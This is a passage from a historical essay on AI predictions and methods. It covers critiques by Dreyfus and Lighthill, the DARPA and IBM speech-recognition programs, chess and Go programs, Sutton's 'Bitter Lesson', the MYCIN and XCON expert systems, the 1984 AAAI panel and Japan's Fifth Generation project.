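The longest early reply was *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a draft memo by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert. Papert accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong, and enjoyed pointing out that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press. Dreyfus had lost to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, in 1967.

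Dreyfus's loss to a chess program has been a favorite story in AI ever since, but it proved less than his opponents wanted. He had written in 1965 that no existing program played even amateur chess. The game showed that this was out of date and that the field was not stagnating, at least in chess, but it had no bearing on his argument about horses and goldenrod.

Papert's objections to Dreyfus's reasoning were better. He wrote that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. For instance, Dreyfus had argued that a machine could not search an enormous list of facts in time, which assumes that it must read every item. Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the capacity of computers. Perhaps the tasks were beyond the "puny machines" of the first decade, but a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them. In Papert's words, Dreyfus recognized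 "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Computing capacity has since grown by much more than a million times, and the systems that succeeded needed most of that growth.

Other replies conceded more. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, called the brothers' history approximately correct as far as it went, but said he had expected AI to be difficult ever since he proposed programs with common sense in 1958. Newell acknowledged that none of the answers to Dreyfus had engaged with his main objection, that nobody can break the context of human action down into separate elements, but called it "a nonissue as far as AI is concerned". In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of the 1972 book agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence, but questioned how much that showed. This is fair, because bad forecasts by an idea's supporters are only weak evidence that the idea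 is wrong.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The head of Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, asked Sir James Lighthill for advice on whether to fund AI. Lighthill was a leading expert on fluid dynamics who said he had no previous acquaintance with the subject. In his 1973 report, he wrote that the hopes of 1950 and 1960 were "very far from having been realized", and that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised. British funding shrank afterwards.

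Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer to search, and did not use phenomenology. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 ways to play the next three moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. Lighthill also applied the idea to knowledge bases. A program with 1,000 facts can combine them into about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Ten times as many facts produce about a thousand times as many groups of three. This was a specific reason to expect trouble from a very large knowledge base, eleven years before Cyc began.

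In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the whole purpose of their heuristics, or rules of thumb, was to reduce it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the point in complaining that programs succeeded only if people put in detailed knowledge of the subject. McCarthy saw finding ways to represent knowledge as the central problem, and most of his colleagues thought they had to make progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves. Nearly the opposite happened later, when networks learned their own representations from data.

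McCarthy had criticisms of his own. He wrote that every so often someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once people had supplied the necessary knowledge, and that some of the inventors had published predictions for specific dates, which failed. He also mentioned his own £250 bet that computers would play chess better than an experienced amateur by 1978, which the chess master David Levy won.

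The combinatorial explosion was not much use for predicting which approach would succeed. Minsky and Papert had made almost the same complaint about neural networks in 1969, that they did well on simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones. Anyone who took both warnings at face value in 1973 would have given up on both symbolic AI and neural networks.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus had more sympathy for neural networks than for symbolic AI. In the 1988 essay, he and his brother complained that researchers had abandoned networks too early, out of a philosophical prejudice in favor of logic. But they thought the revived networks "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". They expected the problem of common sense to reappear, because a network has to generalize from its examples as people would. They suggested that it might need human desires and emotions and something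 like a human body to do that.

By 1992 Dreyfus credited neural networks with "a great advantage" because they could learn to cope with a task without anyone supplying a theory of it. He illustrated the remaining danger with a story, possibly a legend, about an army network trained to recognize tanks in a forest. It had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day.

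Dreyfus's later prediction partly distinguished between symbolic AI and neural networks. He expected symbolic AI to fail because it rested on a false assumption, whereas he thought networks might fail because the task was too hard. This gave some reason to prefer networks. He had given almost none in 1965, and by 1992 Cyc had been running for eight years.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, included the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique among their five case studies. They concluded from these that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgment, and that all forecasters should express more uncertainty. The Dartmouth proposal was obviously overconfident. Dreyfus, who accused the optimists of something that "borders on self-delusion", should also have expressed more uncertainty.

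When Armstrong posted the paper online, a reader objected that famous predictions are a biased sample. People remember outsiders who turned out to be right and experts who were spectacularly wrong, but forget cautious experts and mistaken outsiders. The reply was that polls taken at conferences, which don't have this problem, also seem to show overconfidence. Those polls support the conclusion about experts, but they don't show how much weight Dreyfus's warning deserved. Judging that would also require counting the forgotten philosophers who said that machines would never do things they soon did.

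### Rules, or computers?

Dreyfus made claims about both hand-written rules and digital computers, and often failed to distinguish them. The claims about rules have held up well, since no team has written down enough common sense to produce general intelligence, and symbolic AI had lost its dominant position by about the date he gave. Reviewing the 1992 edition of his book in *Embedded or embodied*, Collins (1996) accepted the predictions but found three essential faults in the case for them.

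Dreyfus's claims about computers were mostly wrong. In 1965 he sorted intelligent activities into four groups. He thought digital computers were suited to rote association and to simple formal tasks such as checkers, of limited use for complex formal tasks such as chess, and of no use for the fourth group. That group included riddles, translation between natural languages, recognition of distorted patterns and problems that nobody has clearly defined. He wrote that real progress on these would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

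In the course slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) checked the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation and found that neural networks now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. By 2026 that exception is hard to defend, because AI systems have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. All of these systems run on digital computers.

Dreyfus allowed one exception to his argument, conceding that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's chemistry, though the calculations would take far too long. Neural networks later succeeded without simulating that chemistry, using very simple imitations of neurons with sufficient data and computing power.

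His claim that common sense requires a body has also fared badly, at least for language. In the 1992 debate, Lenat's side had cited Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who could not use her hands to read braille but acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body and a social life. Language models have none of these in any ordinary sense, yet they answer most everyday questions about objects and people sensibly. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so bodies may still have been necessary at some stage, but the models did not need their own. Lenat was right that common sense could come from reading, though the models learned it without the million hand-written statements that he thought had to come first.

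In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus also quoted with approval a guess by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that was better than any Dreyfus made. Shannon had wondered about a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus took this to mean that the digital computer was the wrong machine, but large neural networks, which are programs for digital computers, fit Shannon's description quite well.

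## Speech recognition and board games

Dreyfus and Lighthill argued in general terms about what hand-written rules could achieve. In speech recognition and board games, researchers tried hand-written expertise, search and learning on the same tasks, and could tell from error rates and match results which worked best.

### The speech program of 1971 to 1976

John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories executive who had chaired ALPAC, attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its attraction to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He also argued, much as Bar-Hillel had, that a machine able to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, judged that the letter damaged research even more than the ALPAC report had.

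DARPA nevertheless began a five-year program in 1971. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list its targets in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It had to handle 1,000 words within an artificial grammar and a narrow task, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. A sentence counted as understood if the system sent the right query to its database, even if it misheard a word. The planners gave the effort to meet these targets by 1976 "a moderate chance of success."

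Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Its builders put their knowledge of sounds, words and grammar into separate modules, which read and wrote guesses on a shared "blackboard". Each guess had a credibility rating. If a recording left it unclear whether someone had said "till" or "tell" before "Bob", and "rings" or "brings" after it, the blackboard could hold all four possible phrases. A scheduler chose which module to run next, favoring those that could extend the most credible guesses.

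The program's first pass proposed only about 75 percent of the words people had spoken. On average, it ranked the right word between fourth and fifth, among some twenty wrong ones. The program could not follow every possibility, so it sometimes discarded the correct one.

Harpy came from the same university and used the same vocabulary and grammar, but it did most of its computation before anyone spoke. A compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and rules for how sounds change where words meet. In 13 hours it produced a single network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Harpy then went through a recording one short segment at a time, scoring how well each path matched so far and dropping any path whose score fell too far below the best. If the best path scores 90 and the allowed gap is 10, a path scoring 83 is kept and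 one scoring 75 is dropped. More paths survive an unclear passage than a clear one. With this method, called beam search, Harpy usually had to examine only about 3 percent of the network.

The final results, from September 1976, were:

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Average number of words the grammar allowed next | Computing per second of speech (millions of instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
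| Harpy | 5% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% with one grammar, 26% with another | 33 and 46 | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 196 | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 105 | 92 |

HWIM and the SDC system had much harder grammars, so their scores are weak evidence about their designs. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate is also unreliable, because it comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, reported an error rate of 16 percent on about 100 sentences with the simpler grammar.

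Harpy clearly met the targets, and Erman and colleagues, who had built its rival, Hearsay-II, explained why. Harpy needed so little computation to follow a path that it could keep unpromising ones for longer, and it rarely discarded the right answer. It also had better rules for the joins between words. It was easier to debug because test runs took little computation, while Hearsay-II went through a major redesign very late. Erman and colleagues still expected Harpy's simple network to cause trouble once harder tasks required more complex kinds of knowledge.

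Harpy's success was a victory for search over an elaborate way of coordinating expertise, but people had still written its grammar and joining rules by hand. Harpy did learn pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings, using semi-automatic methods described in Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Its network came from Dragon, an earlier statistical program that James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon searched every path and got 49 percent of sentences right, according to Baker's *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975). That was better than the first Hearsay program, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. Harpy's designers removed the transition probabilities from Dragon's network and added pruning.

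Reddy called the program one of the few examples in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget.

### IBM counts words

IBM began its own speech research in 1972. According to *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), the company worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything customers wanted, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer, when only four of its members knew anything about speech.

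The group treated recognition as a probability problem, using the formula that IBM's researchers later applied to translation. The program looks for the words *W* that maximize P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*), where *A* is the recorded sound. The group used hidden Markov models to estimate P(*A* | *W*), the probability of the sound given the words. Such a model represents a word as a chain of states that nobody observes directly. Each state has probabilities of producing various sounds and of passing to the next state, and a training program estimates these probabilities from recordings.

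P(*W*), the probability that someone would say those words at all, was harder. A linguist in the group, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group counted sequences of three words instead. If "patient was" occurs 200 times in a body of text and "discharged" follows it 30 times, the estimated probability of "discharged" after those two words is 15 percent. A sequence missing from the text would get a probability of zero, and the program could then never recognize it. To avoid this, the group combined the three-word estimates with estimates for pairs and single words.

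By 1984 IBM had a recognizer called Tangora that could transcribe dictated office letters in real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to train the system first and pause between words. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, described a version with a 20,000-word vocabulary. A new user had to record only about 20 minutes of speech. Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988), in *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition*, credited hidden Markov models for much of this ease of training and for the system's accuracy.

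Jelinek's memoir is not entirely reliable as history. He called Dragon clearly the best system of DARPA's 1970s program, which Carnegie Mellon's figures contradict, and he illustrated that program with test sentences from the 1980s. But he was frank about his own group's expectations. Although they were outperforming their rivals without a grammar, they did not foresee how well they could do without one. They thought their word counts were crude and were "sure" that a proper grammar would do better, and in 1987 they paid for a large collection of hand-analyzed English sentences from which a program could learn one.

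### The shared tests

DARPA started a new speech program in 1986 under Charles Wayne, who had every group use the same training and test material and the same automatic scoring. Liberman recalls that many researchers complained this was like going back to kindergarten. The main task had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and consisted of questions about naval ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?"

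Hand-written rules were still competing with statistical methods in 1987. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a March workshop, includes a Carnegie Mellon recognizer with more than 150 rules, most of them for working out how people might pronounce a word in running speech. Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose HWIM system had misunderstood more than half its sentences in 1976, presented BYBLOS, which used hidden Markov models. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, reported that BYBLOS had achieved the highest accuracy to date on the government's 1,000-word test.

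They had also tried giving BYBLOS more expert knowledge. When phonological rules supplied about two pronunciations per word, the system did worse than with one, which surprised the researchers. Each extra pronunciation made a word easier to confuse with others, and the statistical models had already learned how neighboring sounds affect each other. The builders of Sphinx, another Carnegie Mellon system, removed all their alternative pronunciations at the researchers' suggestion, and its performance "improved dramatically". This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers changed the amount of hand-written knowledge in a working system and measured the result.

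Lee, Rabiner and colleagues wrote in *Acoustic Modeling of Subword Units for Large Vocabulary Speaker Independent Speech Recognition* (1989) that several systems could now recognize 90 to 95 percent of words in fluent speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary, without training on the speaker. Makhoul and Schwartz wrote in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* that word errors had fallen more than fivefold in about a decade.

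Speech recognizers still used some hand-written knowledge. BYBLOS needed a pronouncing dictionary, and its builders also supplied some knowledge of grammar. IBM could count three-word sequences in about 250 million words of text, but the builders of a system for a new application might have only 1,000 sentences. Schwartz and colleagues therefore grouped words into classes, so that a sentence about one ship counted as evidence about every ship. This kind of knowledge substituted for data and was most useful when data was scarce.

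Pierce was right that early speech researchers learned little from their elaborate systems, and shared tests were a good remedy. But he was wrong about how much a machine would have to understand. By 2010 Liberman could describe speech recognition as quite workable in many applications, after decades of small improvements and no major breakthrough. Speech recognizers used counts of word sequences to do much of what Pierce thought required a native speaker's knowledge. In the 2010s, neural networks replaced most of the remaining parts of these systems.

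### Chess and Go

Most game programs search ahead through possible moves and replies, and use an evaluation formula to score the positions they reach. People can write this formula by hand, or a program can learn it from games.

In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a chess program could search through possible moves and score the resulting positions with a formula. His sample formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program could examine every move to a fixed depth, or only plausible moves, as people do. Shannon preferred the selective type, and so did many researchers after him. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, worked for years on a program that would choose moves as a master does, but it never became a serious player. In 1973 the leading American program, from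 Northwestern University, switched to examining every move, and this approach dominated computer chess for decades.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Its designers worked out the about 8,000 features of its evaluation function with help from grandmasters. Hand-written knowledge had by then proved the weaker way to choose which moves to consider, but Deep Blue still used it to judge which positions were good.

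That second kind lasted another twenty years. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It later played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, and won 155 games and lost 6, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the last of their hand-written evaluation in 2024. The first such networks had learned partly from positions scored by the hand-written evaluation.

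In Go, search could not make up for weak evaluation. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who is ahead. Programmers wrote large collections of patterns and rules instead. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur and Go researcher, gave one of the best programs a 29-stone head start and won. The first big improvement came in 2006, when Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone judged positions by playing many partly random games to the end and counting the wins. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined this kind of search with neural networks trained on human games and then on games against themselves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that beat Lee.

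Learned programs had also replaced hand-coded ones in backgammon, much earlier. In 1979 a program with a hand-written evaluation function beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, in a short match, with some luck from the dice. Gerald Tesauro's Neurogammon, a neural network trained on expert games, won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself and within a few years played nearly as well as the best humans.

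The table adds translation and two other fields with a similar history. Dates are approximate, since old and new methods often coexisted for years.

| Field | When hand-written knowledge led | When it was overtaken | By what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: which moves to examine | 1950s to early 1970s | From 1973 | Search through every move |
| Speech recognition | 1960s to mid-1980s | 1987–1989 | Hidden Markov models trained on recordings |
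| Backgammon | 1970s and 1980s | 1989–1992 | Neural networks, trained on expert games and then by self-play |
| Grammatical analysis of English | 1960s to early 1990s | About 1995 | Statistical programs trained on sentences that people had analyzed |
| Machine translation | 1950s to early 2000s | About 2005 | Statistics from translated texts, then neural networks |
| Go | 1960s to 2006 | 2006–2016 | Search with random games, then neural networks |
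| Recognizing objects in photographs | 1960s to 2011, latterly as hand-designed features for learning programs | 2012 | Deep neural networks |
| Chess: how good a position is | 1950s to 2017 | 2017–2020 | Neural networks, trained by self-play or on scored positions |

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards), generalized from several of these cases in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a general method does better by using far more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. In his view, search and learning are the two methods that can make use of unlimited computing. He thought researchers should build programs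 that can make discoveries for themselves, instead of building in "how we think we think".

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech and computer vision. His essay simplifies the history. He wrote that statistical methods beat human knowledge in DARPA's speech competition of the 1970s, but the winner was Harpy, which had a hand-written grammar. Statistical methods won in the tests of the late 1980s. Deep Blue relied on both computing power and the human expertise in its evaluation function. These corrections change the dates more than the overall trend, because search or learning ends up ahead in every row of the table.

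A bigger weakness of the lesson as a forecast is that "eventually" does not specify a date. It took about 15 years to get from IBM's first speech research to the decisive benchmarks, and nearly 70 years to get from Shannon's formula to AlphaZero. Someone with a product to deliver in five years could accept everything Sutton wrote and still sensibly write rules by hand.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied within a week in a post called "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the designers of the networks then best at labeling images had built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, instead of leaving the networks to learn it. People also chose the problem, designed the network and collected the training data. He added that such systems need far more examples and electricity than a person does, and that computing was no longer getting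 cheaper at the old rate. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

Brooks was right that human design still played a part, though later image networks worked well with much less of that particular assumption once they had enough data. But his examples give little support to hand-coding knowledge. Designing a network that can learn about any object is very different from writing down facts about each one, and Brooks himself had spent the 1980s building robots that had no symbolic models of the world.

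Language models are harder to classify. In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was an interesting question whether they fit the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge from text people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

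AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero are a precedent for replacing hand-coded knowledge with learning. But a Go program can play millions of games, each with a clear winner, and few practical problems allow anything like that. The success of language models supports the narrow lesson that people should not write the rules themselves, but not the broader one that human knowledge is a handicap, since these models got most of their knowledge from people.

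### Cases that the lesson leaves out

Sutton chose fields where hand-written knowledge had lost, but many others still rely on it. Tax software, compilers, payroll systems, railway signaling and computer algebra all run on explicit rules. Researchers once regarded some of this work as AI. Programs for symbolic integration, which solve calculus problems by manipulating formulas, were among the successes of the 1960s, but people stopped calling them AI once they worked reliably. A list of AI fields made today will therefore miss some of the best results for hand-written rules. AI systems now write some of this software, but it still runs on explicit rules.

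Tax law and algebra already consist of rules that people have written down, so a programmer can copy them and know when the job is done. Nobody has such a rulebook for hearing a vowel, judging a Go position, or using common sense. An observer in 1984 could have noticed this similarity and taken it as a reason to doubt Cyc.

People could hardly have drawn this lesson in 1984. Only the first of the table's eight cases had been settled by then, and it involved search, not learning. IBM had evidence about speech, and its researchers had taught their methods in Italy in 1980 and at MIT in 1983, but the public tests were still years away. Meanwhile, medical and chemical programs such as PUFF and DENDRAL seemed to show that adding expert knowledge was what worked.

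By 1995 other methods had overtaken hand-coding in four of the eight tasks, with speech, backgammon and grammatical analysis the new additions. This was enough to make a careful observer suspicious of any large hand-coding project, although all four tasks, unlike Cyc's, had an agreed score by which a program could improve. By 2005 machine translation was just becoming the fifth. The best Go programs still relied on hand-written patterns that year, and so did the evaluation functions of the best chess programs.

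## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

In 1984 the best evidence for hand-written knowledge came from expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow field. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and XCON, which checked orders for computers, are among the best documented. Both did their jobs well, and their builders frankly recorded how much work the rules took.

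### Writing MYCIN's rules

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Under one rule, if an organism of uncertain identity is gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

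Unlike the toy program for rashes, which worked forward from facts to conclusions, MYCIN worked backward from the question of what to treat. It searched for rules that could answer that question and turned each of their conditions into a new question. When no rule could answer a question, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

MYCIN took the certainty of a rule's weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If a doctor is sure of the stain but gives the rod shape .9 and growth in air .7, the rule above yields 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, it closes half of the remaining gap to certainty:

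0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

The rules came from long conversations with specialists. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes the routine. A specialist told an engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that the program still handled them correctly. If it didn't, the two discussed the problem and tried again. If it did, the specialist tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the cycle began again. In later versions, software also looked for pairs of rules that had the same conditions but contradicted each other.

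To decide whether a rule deserved .6 or .8, some specialists needed to see the numbers on similar rules, and sometimes they also had to understand how the program would use the rule. The team had assumed that a specialist could write a new rule without looking at the others. Specialists found the first step, laying out their knowledge, the hardest, because the words they used with a novice were probably inadequate for solving difficult problems. The team had called this transfer of knowledge a bottleneck since its work on DENDRAL, and considered the slow cycle of repairs one of the main problems in building an expert system.

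Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions, an average of 55.5 percent of the faculty's and 30 percent of the student's. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the test shows it was about as good as the specialists, at least on these ten cases.

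MYCIN was never used on hospital wards. Its builders had planned to test it there but retired its medical knowledge in 1978, as they recalled in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera first, and MYCIN had no concept of death. McCarthy admitted that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea as well, and the experts he asked disagreed about whether such gaps made the program unfit for sale.

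### XCON and its upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were unique and about a fifth lacked something essential. Several attempts to check orders with conventional programs had failed. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program for the job, first called R1 and later XCON. It had to arrange about 90 components per machine, from a list of some 400.

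| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | The prototype handles simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | It has rules for special cases |
| June 1980 | 500 | A rewritten version does the same work with less duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | It has new features and fills gaps that users found |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | It covers every VAX-11 computer that DEC makes in the US |
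| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

McDermott had guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed, but it contained about a third. The special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected that it would soon get at least 90 percent of orders right. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Wrong or missing rules caused around two-fifths of these reports, or roughly one order in six. The other reports came from faulty component data, input errors and users' misunderstandings. McDermott concluded that the program had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

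XCON improved and became essential to DEC. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was thought to save the company $25 million a year, according to the teaching notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC's own staff later put the net return from XCON and related programs above $40 million a year. Neither figure comes from an independent audit, but DEC kept paying for the program, which suggests it was worth having.

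XCON needed a lot of maintenance. Polit, a DEC employee, judged in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take XCON over. To avoid repeating the experience, DEC started giving its maintainers a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987, when *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules, the program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. If half the rules changed every year, DEC's staff were revising about a dozen each working day. The company was rewriting the whole program in a new language designed to make changes easier.

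### Why success did not spread

Developers could reuse an inference engine in a new field, as they did with MYCIN's for PUFF, but they had to interview experts again to get the new field's knowledge. These interviews did not get much easier as more systems were built.

The successes also came from carefully chosen problems. MYCIN's builders recommended their method for problems that have a fixed list of possible answers and a limited vocabulary, and that take experts some time to think through but not dozens of hours. These conditions exclude most common-sense reasoning, which is instant and has no fixed list of answers.

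XCON's success was also partly luck. McDermott had nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which posed the same problem in the abstract. But the PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and its rules for combining them were vaguer. He thought that if he had chosen it, the program would probably never have been adopted at DEC. XCON began with a VAX instead, and two DEC employees soon extended it to a second VAX model because much of the knowledge was the same.

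Even within one field, rules written for one purpose were hard to use for another. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program, which contains much tax law but cannot give tax advice unless someone recodes that law. MYCIN kept its knowledge separate from its program, which helped, but its rules had the same form whether they stated a definition, a cause, a statistical pattern or a doctor's rule of thumb. This made little difference to MYCIN's prescriptions, but it was a handicap when the team wanted to use the rules to teach students.

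Frequent and unpredictable changes in the law had also limited the practical use of legal expert systems, according to *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992).

All of these difficulties except the one about law were on record by the mid-1980s. An observer could have concluded from them that the work of writing down every field's knowledge by hand would never end, but Lenat concluded that expert systems needed a shared foundation of common sense, which Cyc was supposed to provide.

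### The 1984 panel

By August 1984 businesses were investing so eagerly that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel in Austin on whether the field was heading for a collapse. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote XCON), described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's new program in military AI would fail because its autonomous vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation project and every startup would also fail, and funding would disappear. Some people were calling this the "AI Winter". McDermott thought neither this nor a milder version was very likely.

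Roger Schank, also of Yale, was much gloomier. He noticed that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training, many of whom had only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to produce less than their employers hoped. He thought the companies' presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials, and research would suffer along with business. He also worried that students would come to think a PhD meant building another expert system. Ten years earlier a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much, and he now conceded that the work might take more than fifty years.

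John McDermott, XCON's author, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI and thought they would become better informed instead. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he named several but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among the companies, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

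Histories of AI often credit Minsky with the same warning as Schank, but he does not speak in the transcript. It mentions him only as a guest at a seminar that one panelist had attended that week.

Schank and Ohlander were right about business. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, collapsed around 1987, and many expert-system companies shrank or closed. DARPA also cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, contrary to Ohlander's forecast. Drew McDermott had described much of this beforehand but dismissed the possibility.

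Most of the panel discussed only a commercial slump, not whether the approach was a dead end on the way to general intelligence. Schank came closer to that question when he told a property developer that nobody yet knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer. But he thought this needed more science of the same general kind. His own programs used hand-written "scripts" for events such as a restaurant meal to understand stories. He said that machines would need tremendous amounts of knowledge "or else get them to learn them on their own", but did not say which he expected to work.

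B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University gave the most useful warning for someone assessing Cyc. He complained that people saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules on a faster machine. He thought the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker ones of how to use it. He wanted better theories and did not suggest that learning from data might replace them.

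### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in October 1981 and opened its research institute, ICOT, in April 1982. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed about forty young researchers on loan from computer companies and national laboratories. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then two kinds of integrated circuit, and the fifth was meant to process knowledge. The early plans included translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy, machines that understood speech and pictures, and very large knowledge bases.

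The planners chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer runs it by searching for a proof. For example, a rule might define a grandparent as a parent of a parent. To find Ann's grandparents, the computer looks up her parents and then their parents. Different processors can search for her mother's parents and her father's parents at the same time, so logic programming seemed well suited to computers with many processors. Each match between a question and a rule or fact is one logical inference. ICOT aimed for 100 million to a billion inferences per second, when existing machines managed at most about 100,000.

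Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the project famous with their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They thought the project was unlikely to succeed completely within ten years, but warned that even partial success could give Japan control of the market. They wanted an American effort to match Japan's. Feigenbaum was not a neutral judge, because he had helped found two companies that sold AI software.

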